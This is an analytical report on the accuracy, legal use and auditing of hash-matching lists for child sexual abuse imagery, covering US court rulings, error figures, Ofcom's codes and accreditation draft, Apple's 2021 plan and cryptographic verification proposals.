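Belgium received about 15,000 of these reports in 2021, and only 40% contained material that broke Belgian law, according to the Stanford researchers. The other 60% is not an error rate for any list, because the total mixes hash matches with classifier flags and user complaints. Companies also report under US law, and a picture that is illegal there may be lawful in a country with different rules on age. To explain the Belgian figure, wrong entries would have to be more than 5,000 times as common as Concentrix found them to be on NCMEC's list.

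Totals for the whole system have the same problem. Grimm's *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) compares the figures that large internet companies and NCMEC publish. By NCMEC's own account, only about half of the reports it receives are actionable. It marks the rest "informational", a label that covers reports with too little detail as well as pictures that NCMEC knows to be viral or memes. Each file also appeared 2.09 times on average in 2023, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of distinct pictures.

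Police may also close a report even though the match was correct. Meta once examined 150 accounts that it had reported to NCMEC and found no malicious intent in more than 75% of them. Some users had shared a picture to express disgust, others as a tasteless joke, and some were teenagers consensually exchanging pictures of themselves. If police took no action in such cases, the number of reports closed without action would include correct matches.

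Reversed decisions come closer to measuring mistakes, but only three of the companies Grimm surveyed publish them. In 2023 Meta reversed 3.1% of its removals for child sexual exploitation, Microsoft reversed 1.1% of its account closures, and Pinterest reversed 12.8%. Meta's figure is about ten times the 0.32% it gave the European Commission for the same year, presumably because the two cover different sets of content. These rates again combine all detection methods. They also leave out users who never appealed and include any whose appeals succeeded by mistake.

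Grimm also describes a wrong entry that people exploited to get others banned. In 2023, Discord users tricked others into posting a harmless picture of a boy at a computer, and Discord closed the accounts of those who did. The picture apparently came from the opening of a video whose later part counts as CSAM. Discord's staff had hashed too much of the video, including the harmless start, so the tricksters didn't need to forge a match. A police officer who opened the picture would see at once that it was innocent, but the user would already have lost the account, and nobody outside Discord might ever have looked. Grimm relies partly on discussions on Reddit and YouTube, and the number of people affected is unknown.

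### May police open a matched file without a warrant?

The US dispute is about the private search doctrine. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not private companies. If a company has already searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did.

Two Supreme Court cases help determine when police need a warrant to examine something a private party has already searched. In *Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called in federal agents. The agents could look inside without a warrant because it was virtually certain that they would learn nothing the workers had not. In *Walter* (1980), people who had received a shipment of films by mistake read the explicit descriptions on the boxes but could not make out the films themselves. FBI agents needed a warrant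 to play the films because that went further than the private search.

Courts disagree about which of these a hash match resembles:

| Court | Case | May police open a matched file that nobody at the company viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Only with a warrant |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Only with a warrant |
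| Wisconsin Supreme Court | *Gasper* (January 2026) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Only with a warrant |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Left open |

Judge Newsom set out the case for allowing it in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). A Google employee had looked at a file and classified it as child pornography, and the software later found the same file in Brillhart's account. Newsom reasoned that the software only saves a second person from repeating the first one's work, and is less likely to confuse two pictures than a person comparing them by eye. He rejected the comparison with the labels in *Walter* because a label describes what is in the box, while a hash is computed from the contents.

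The Fourth Circuit compared an unopened file to a sealed envelope. A hash is a string of characters, and nobody can tell from it what the picture shows, so the detective learned something new when she looked at the picture. The judges added that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Lowers could not have objected to a police search of a stranger's files, so Google's earlier look at a stranger's copy could not remove his privacy in his own copy.

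The judges also wrote that, even if the matching were perfect, the employee who first judged the picture might have been mistaken, and an officer would then be looking at somebody's lawful private file. This seems the best answer to the Eleventh Circuit, whose "virtual certainty" is that two files are the same, not that the employee was right about what the file shows. Newsom could reply that police have always been free to follow up a private person's mistaken tip, but in *Jacobsen* the workers had examined the same parcel that the agents opened, whereas nobody had examined the defendant's own file.

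Such a mismatch has reached court at least once. According to the Fourth Circuit's summary of *Holmes* (2024), Facebook reported two images after a hash match, and an FBI agent opened them without a warrant. The images did not meet the federal definition of child pornography. The list entry may still have been correct under Facebook's own rules, since companies must report "apparent" CSAM, a wider category than material a court would find illegal.

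Approximate matching weakens the argument from certainty. In the Washington case, Google used its video tool, CSAI Match, which also flags slightly altered copies and videos that mix listed footage with harmless material. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and declined to be the first. The Wisconsin judges had perhaps come close to doing so, because Snapchat found Gasper's video with PhotoDNA, which also matches altered copies. But according to Courthouse News, Gasper admitted what the video showed and argued only that nobody at Snapchat had watched it.

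In April 2026, Gasper asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his appeal, according to the docket in *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). The petition in *Blocker v. United States* (2026), filed in October, raises a different question: whether users give up their protection when they accept a company's terms of service. The Seventh Circuit had ruled against Blocker on that point in May. Judge Randolph, concurring in the Washington case, took a similar view and compared matching software to a drug-sniffing dog.

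The Fourth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that hotel guests expect a cleaner to enter the room but not the police. If courts accept the terms-of-service argument, the reliability of hash matching will no longer affect whether police need a warrant. Police could open any file a company reported under such terms, including one that only a classifier had flagged.

### Would a warrant catch the mistake?

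A judge must approve a warrant, but the judge doesn't see the picture either. The officer's application describes the match, and courts usually accept that as enough. Devin's Digest (2026), a legal blog, reports that an appeals court ruled in May 2026 that a match "amply supports" the inference that illegal files are on a suspect's devices, even if agents have not viewed the matched file. In that case the suspect was also sharing files with explicit names, which strengthened the application.

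The Washington detective did apply for a warrant to view the reported files, at a prosecutor's request, but the magistrate judge refused because he thought a warrant was unnecessary. The detective then opened all the files. A warrant rule protects the privacy of people whose files turn out to be lawful, because it makes police give a reason before looking. It would seldom reveal a wrong database entry or a false match, since the warrant application relies on the same match.

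Human review before the report does more to catch a wrong match. If an employee opens the file, the company can drop a false match without involving the police. If the company does report the file, NCMEC and the police can view it without a warrant, even in the circuits that are strictest about unviewed files.

Winning the legal argument may not help a defendant much. The Fourth Circuit held that the detective had searched Lowers's files illegally, but it still let prosecutors use the evidence from his apartment because too much had happened between the search and the discovery of that evidence. The D.C. Circuit assumed that the detective in its case had broken the rules, but it upheld the conviction because he had later relied in good faith on the magistrate judge.

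### Where the courts' error rates come from

Courts that trust hash matching often cite very low error rates. In *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025), the Tenth Circuit accepted evidence that PhotoDNA's error rate was one in 50 billion, a figure that began as a design target and that no published test supports. The court also accepted that a hash is unique to one image. That fairly describes a cryptographic hash, but PhotoDNA is designed to give similar hashes to similar pictures. The detective who wrote the warrant application had not understood the difference.

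A year later, the Eleventh Circuit cited the same one-in-50-billion figure as support for hash matching in general. But the hash in Brillhart's case seems to have been MD5, which matches only exact copies, so the figure was for a different technology.

In *Miller*, the Eleventh Circuit also quoted a chance of one in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 (2⁶³) that two different files would share a hash. The court took the number from a 2015 Kentucky ruling, which took it from a state agency's manual. The figure greatly overstates the risk of an accidental MD5 match. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so the chance that two unrelated files would share one is about one in 2¹²⁸.

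Neither number covers deliberate collisions. Grimm criticises NCMEC for telling Congress that images with the same MD5 hash are identical, because researchers can make two different files with the same hash. The publicly known attacks require the forger to create both files, so somebody would first have to get one of them onto the list. That makes MD5 hard to exploit here, but the possibility of a collision is still a reason to open the file before accusing anyone.

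The Fourth Circuit looked hardest for evidence that Google's matching was reliable, and found none. The trial judge had called the matching "exceedingly reliable", and the government's lawyer repeated the figure of 9.2 quintillion on appeal. When asked which expert had supplied it, the lawyer conceded that none had and that the trial judge had relied on other cases. The record did not show how often Google's software matched different files, or how often its reviewers misjudged a picture. The Fourth Circuit held that the government has to prove that the technology is reliable, whereas the Sixth Circuit, in *Miller*, had left it to the defendant to prove that it wasn't.

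A defendant can hardly challenge the system's accuracy without access to it. Rosenschein asked for the programs and hash values behind NCMEC's reports, and the courts refused because he could question witnesses instead. In the Eleventh Circuit case, an e-crimes investigator and a Google records custodian gave the evidence of accuracy, and nobody contradicted them.

Appeals also give a biased picture of how often matches are wrong. Police found about 21,000 illegal images and videos on Rosenschein's devices, so nobody had much reason to doubt the original match. If an officer opens a report and finds a family photograph, there is no prosecution, no appeal and usually no public record. Judges therefore see the matches that held up and could easily conclude that all matches are correct.

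### People the police clear

In all these cases, the remedy is to keep evidence out of a trial, which helps only people who face one. It does nothing about the copies of a cleared person's files and account details that the company, NCMEC and one or more police forces may hold. In the Virginia case, two police offices handled the report before it reached a third in another state, and when Chesapeake closed its file, it sent all the information it had to North Carolina. A wrongly reported person would have to find out which of these bodies held a record, and might not know a report existed unless the police contacted them.

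## Who audits the lists?

The organisations that run the lists do most of the checking themselves, and outsiders need their permission to examine an entry. NCMEC appears to be the only large operator that has let an outside company look at every file on its list and then published the result. Regulators in the UK, Australia and the EU have set rules for the platforms that use the lists, but none inspects the entries.

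### Why outsiders can't look

An auditor has to see an image to judge whether it belongs on a list of abuse images, and possessing such an image is a crime in most countries. Few organisations qualify for the legal exceptions. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote for the regulator, concluded that even testing detection software on such material would require formal agreements with the few bodies allowed to hold it and a highly secure place to do the work. Concentrix avoided the problem by sending its moderators to an NCMEC office.

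An auditor with only the hashes could not judge the original pictures, and operators have good reasons not to share the hashes. Someone with a copy of a list could find out which pictures it would miss, or forge harmless pictures that match it. Forging a PhotoDNA match now takes seconds or minutes.

The hashes may also reveal something about victims. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues tested four perceptual hash functions, including PhotoDNA and the PDQ function that NCMEC's Take It Down service uses. They recovered approximate pictures from the hashes, with recognisable features such as hair colour and face shape. They used celebrity portraits, so part of the likeness may arise because every picture was a face. They still recommend guarding hashes almost as carefully as the original images. At the time,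 Take It Down's website told users that nobody could recreate a picture from its hash.

Hawkes and colleagues propose that services match images using cryptographic protocols that protect the hashes. This would give victims more privacy, but platforms might then have even less to examine when an entry looked wrong.

These reasons for restricting access to a list are also reasons to keep auditors out, but they apply to the entries, not to statistics about them. An operator could publish how many wrong entries it deleted last year, how many complaints it received and how long it took to settle them, without helping a forger or exposing a victim. NCMEC published the number of files that Concentrix disputed, and nobody has suggested that this made its list less secure.

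### What has each list had checked?

| List | What has somebody checked? | Who checked it? | How often? | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Every file on the list in 2023 | Concentrix | Once | Yes, 59 of 538,922 files disputed, 55 of them clearly wrong |
| IWF | Individual gradings | Its own quality assurance team | Routinely | The number of files reviewed, but not the number corrected |
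| GIFCT | The rules for adding entries, and how members use the database | A working group led by START | Once, in 2024 | Yes, but without an error rate |
| GIFCT | Individual entries | Members that choose to comment | At any time | Yes, about 2% of hashes have feedback |
| Meta's banks | Usually one bank at a time, plus entries that trigger an alert | Meta | Varies by bank | No, Meta refused to publish error rates |
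| Meta's banks | Single entries that come up in a case | The Oversight Board | Rarely | Yes |
| StopNCII | Uploads that match an entry | Participating platforms | When a match occurs | No |

NCMEC's list has grown a lot since the audit, but an auditor could check it again in less than eight weeks by drawing 30,000 files at random. The sample would contain about three clearly wrong entries if their share were still about one in 9,800 (55 of 538,922), and about 30 if it had risen to one in 1,000, so the auditor would almost certainly notice the increase. At the speed of Concentrix's moderators, reviewing each file twice would take between 63 and 105 hours of viewing in total, roughly a twentieth of the time the moderators spent in 2023.

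An auditor who wanted to know the risk to users would also examine the entries with the most matches, which platforms could identify.

The IWF could invite an audit of this kind. GIFCT could arrange only a partial one, and StopNCII could not arrange one at all, because they lack the original files.

### What an audit can test

**Entries.** Concentrix tested whether the files on the list deserved to be there, which is the only way to find wrong entries systematically.

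The hash function is the easiest part for outsiders to test, because they don't need illegal images to count false matches. Researchers with a copy of the function can run it on ordinary photographs, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did with celebrity portraits. But only bodies with lawful access to abuse images can measure how many altered ones a function misses. Outsiders also don't know Microsoft's threshold for PhotoDNA.

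A platform's settings include the match threshold, the products it checks, how often it fetches new entries, and whether a person reviews a match before the platform acts on it. Poor settings can produce bad results from a good list. In 2025, Amazon's loose threshold and lack of human review led to more than a million false reports. Inspecting the list or the hash function would not have predicted this, so an auditor would need access to the company's systems.

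**Consequences for users.** An auditor could take a sample of matches and trace each one to its outcome, such as a removed post, a closed account, a police visit or no action. Only a study like this would show how many people mistaken matches have harmed, but no organisation appears to combine the records it would need. The platform knows who appealed, NCMEC knows which reports it forwarded, and the police know whom they cleared.

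No published audit of any of the five lists covers all four. The Oversight Board came closest to tracing consequences when it investigated the Colombian cartoon, but it examined only one entry, and Meta barred it from publishing the number of removals.

### What Ofcom requires

Ofcom puts its recommendations in codes of practice. A platform that follows the codes counts as meeting the related duties under the UK's Online Safety Act, but it may choose other measures instead.

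Under the code for CSAM, a platform should take its hashes from a body with expertise in identifying the material. That body should have arrangements for checking content before listing it, reviewing entries suspected to be wrong, updating the list and keeping it secure. This is a sensible description of what the IWF and NCMEC already do. But the code relies on the list operator's own procedures, and an operator can meet it without an outside audit.

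Ofcom took a more detailed approach to intimate images, where the lists are harder to trust. *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) sets out its aim that services use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. StopNCII never sees the pictures behind its hashes, so Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), which went before Parliament in June, distinguish verified hashes from unverified ones. A hash is verified if someone had determined that the content was intimate image abuse by the time the hash entered the database.

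When an upload matches an unverified hash for the first time, the platform should treat it as suspected illegal content and review it. It can remove later matches without review if it has enough confidence in the system. With perceptual hashing, a change in the settings restarts this process, so the first match under a looser threshold also needs review. A person therefore reviews at least one match for each unverified entry before that entry can cause automatic removals, and entries that never match need no review. If 5,000 entries on a list of a million hashes matched uploads, the platform would need to do about 5,000 first reviews.

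Ofcom also expects a platform that discovers a wrong entry to take reasonable steps to have it removed from every database the platform uses. This is stronger than GIFCT's arrangement, in which members may comment on an entry but usually don't. If a moderator opens a cryptographic match and finds a harmless picture, the entry is wrong, because the two files are the same. If the match was perceptual, the harmless picture might only have a hash near that of a correctly listed one, so under Ofcom's rule the platform should conclude that the entry is wrong only if it reasonably believes that the two hashes are identical.

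Since 2026, identical perceptual hashes have been weaker proof that two pictures are the same, because researchers can now give an unrelated picture exactly the same PhotoDNA hash as a listed one. Operators would be wise to seek a second confirmation before deleting an entry from a list.

Appeals can expose wrong entries too. Under Ofcom's draft consolidated code, a platform that reverses a decision that content was illegal should restore the content or account. Where possible and appropriate, it should also stop its automated systems from taking down the same content again. Meta failed to do this with the cartoon, restoring individual posts but leaving the entry in the bank. But the rule covers only content that a platform has judged illegal, so it wouldn't apply to a picture removed only for breaking the company's own rules.

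### The November 2026 rules

In November, Ofcom announced further rules that will make more companies dependent on the same lists. The rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The IWF says its evidence shaped the rules, and it runs one of the lists those sites are likely to use.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will also have to look for abuse images that nobody has hashed, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

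They also make a mistake more harmful. All platforms that host users' content will have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM. Martin reports exceptions for victims, and potentially for people who promptly report images they did not want, because somebody could send the material as harassment. These exceptions would not obviously cover a person who posted a harmless picture that was on a list by mistake, as some Discord users did in 2023. That person would have to win an appeal, and the moderator would have to look at the picture, not just the match.

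Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it was highly confident only in detection tools for CSAM images. These tools are widely accepted as the most reliable of their kind, but the public evidence for the accuracy of the lists they use comes mainly from one audit of one list.

### Accrediting the software without the list

Ofcom has a stronger power that it has not yet used. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets it serve a company with a technology notice, an order to run accredited detection software. The order can cover CSAM in both public posts and private messages, but terrorist content only where users share it publicly. The software must first meet accuracy standards that the government published on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse).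 By mid-November, Martin reports, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) contains the draft that Ofcom sent to the government in May. Under this draft, developers answer questions and submit evidence, and an assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or appears misleading. The points for each group of questions are converted to a score out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for performance evaluation, which must include its false positive rate, and at least 40 for each other objective.

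Suppose the performance section had five questions. Four answers worth 5 points and one worth 1 would give 21 out of 25, or 84%, which is enough. Three answers worth 5 and two worth 1 would give 68%, which is not.

The objectives belong to four principles, and a tool needs at least 60 for each principle and 60 overall. The overall score is

0.3T + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.1M,

where T is technical performance, F is fairness, R is robustness and M is maintainability. The weights add up to 1, so a tool with at least 60 on every principle always has at least 60 overall. The final requirement therefore excludes nobody who has met the others.

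The draft sets no maximum false positive rate. A developer has to measure the rate, report it and show that the tool suits its intended setting. A tool that wrongly flagged one harmless file in 1,000 would not fail automatically, though an assessor might well judge it unsuitable. There is a reasonable case for leaving this to the assessor, because the acceptable rate depends on the service and on how many people review the flags. But the public will not be able to tell from accreditation alone how often a tool is wrong.

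Accreditation also covers a software product, not the list it uses. Videntifier, which makes matching technology, suggested that Ofcom accredit high-quality databases as well, or require developers to report results against named ones. Ofcom declined in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026), replying that even if it prescribed the test material, it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly.

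That is a good argument for independent testing, which Ofcom had considered. The feasibility study estimated that a scheme would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million to set up with independent tests, and £233,000 to £1.8 million without them. Annual costs in accreditation periods would be £340,000 to £1.1 million with the tests and £146,000 to £628,000 without. The UK's National Crime Agency had also asked who would lawfully supply and store the test images. In May, Ofcom backed auditing documents and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

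Developers also have difficulty getting access to the data. Under the draft, a developer that built its tool without seeing it can ask Ofcom to leave some questions out of the score, including those on comparing the tool's results with expert human judgement. This allowance might keep Ofcom from shutting out companies that obeyed the law on possession, but it could also let a tool pass when nobody had compared its output with the judgement of someone who had seen the pictures.

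Checking entries looks cheap compared with these sums. NCMEC valued the whole Concentrix audit at $300,000, close to the lowest estimate for setting up the UK scheme on paper evidence alone.

### Compulsory questions in Australia, missing answers in the EU

Australia's eSafety issues notices that legally oblige companies to explain what they do, and it publishes findings about named companies. The notices are good at revealing gaps in coverage, such as the parts of Apple's and Google's services that had no hash matching. They are much less likely to reveal a wrong entry, because a company can describe its matching accurately without knowing that the list contains a mistake.

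A temporary exemption from the EU's ePrivacy rules, dating from 2021, let messaging services scan voluntarily for CSAM on condition that, among other things, they report each year the number and ratio of false positives for each technology they used. Companies did not break down their errors this way, and in 2023 the European Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to say definitively whether the exemption was proportionate, although it saw no indication that the exemption was disproportionate. Lawmakers extended the exemption in 2024 without the error data they had required.

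The exemption and its reporting condition lapsed on 3 April 2026. The IWF has campaigned to restore the law. NCMEC has reported that the Council of the EU would reinstate it, while the permanent rules were still under negotiation in early December. A requirement to report errors for each technology would be worth keeping in the permanent rules, but the regulator would also need to define an error, because Google and Meta count errors differently.

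US law does not appear to require any audit of NCMEC's list. NCMEC arranged the 2023 one voluntarily.

### Apple's plan for a list that users could not read

Some researchers and companies have tried to make lists checkable without revealing them. Apple designed the best-known system with NCMEC in August 2021. Each iPhone would have held an encrypted copy of a list. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would have compared it with the list and attached a sealed result. Apple could have opened these results only after an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then have looked at the matching photos before reporting anyone.

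According to Hawkes and colleagues, critics mainly worried that a government might pressure NCMEC or Apple into adding hashes that targeted particular people or communities, or that an attacker might compromise either organisation and add them. A phone owner could not have told a hash of an abuse image from a hash of a protest poster.

Apple offered three safeguards against this and against ordinary errors. First, the list would include an entry only if at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had each submitted it. Second, Apple would publish a single cryptographic hash of the whole encrypted list. Phone owners could compare it with the hash on their own devices, and an auditor could confirm, without seeing any images, that the list contained only entries the organisations had in common. Third, the minimum number of matches would protect against accidental false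 matches and isolated wrong entries, since one harmless picture on the list could not by itself expose an account.

Requiring two organisations to list a file would work best if they judged each picture separately. If each wrongly listed one file in 9,800, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly list about one file in 96 million. But child safety organisations exchange hashes, so one may have copied its entry from the other. They also find the same pictures difficult to judge, especially those of older teenagers.

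The rule would have left out many correct entries too. When the IWF and NCMEC linked their lists in 2019, the IWF had about 420,000 of a combined total of more than 3.5 million hashes. Even if NCMEC had held every IWF entry, a list of only the shared entries would have contained at most about one in seven of the total.

None of the safeguards covers the matching program. Hawkes and colleagues cite research showing that a scanning program could hide a second purpose, such as facial recognition. An auditor who checked only the list would not find it. Apple shelved the plan in 2022, and a year later said that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy.

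### Cryptographic proofs about a hidden list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed cryptographic methods for systems like Apple's. They divide critics' concerns into distrust of the list and distrust of how the system works, and accept that technology alone can't resolve either. Their methods use proofs that show a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it.

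One method lets outside groups certify the list publicly, so that everyone can see who has vouched for it. For example, a phone could refuse any list that lacked approval from both a children's charity and a civil liberties group. The groups, or experts they trust, would still need lawful access to the pictures, so this would move the problem of access to a few named organisations.

Another method lets an operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A newspaper could ask about a famous war photograph, or a protest group about its poster, and check the answer without learning anything else about the list. If Meta had offered this, Colombian protesters could have asked about the police cartoon. The operator would need to limit who could ask, because otherwise an abuser could find out which pictures were not on the list.

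A third method ensures that users learn about a false match, but only after a delay that gives investigators time to act before a suspect finds out. At present, users may never learn that a stranger has opened one of their private photographs and dismissed the match.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Two organisations under different governments | An entry that one government or one organisation slipped in | A mistake that both made, or that one copied from the other |
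| Published fingerprint of the list | A different list on one person's phone, or a secret change | A wrong entry on the published list |
| Minimum number of matches | Most accidental false matches, and a lone wrong entry | Repeated forgeries, and a user with only a few abuse images |
| Approval by named groups | An entry that the groups never approved | An entry that the groups misjudged |
| Proof that a picture is not listed | A wrong entry that somebody suspects | A wrong entry that nobody thinks to ask about |
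| Delayed notice to users | False matches that staff dismissed without telling anyone | Harm that the user suffers before the notice arrives |

No large platform appears to have adopted these proofs. They were designed for phones, where the list sits on a device its owner can examine. Platforms usually match files on their own servers, where users can't see which list is in use. A company could publish a fingerprint of one list and match uploads against another, so someone with inside access would still have to check which list it uses.
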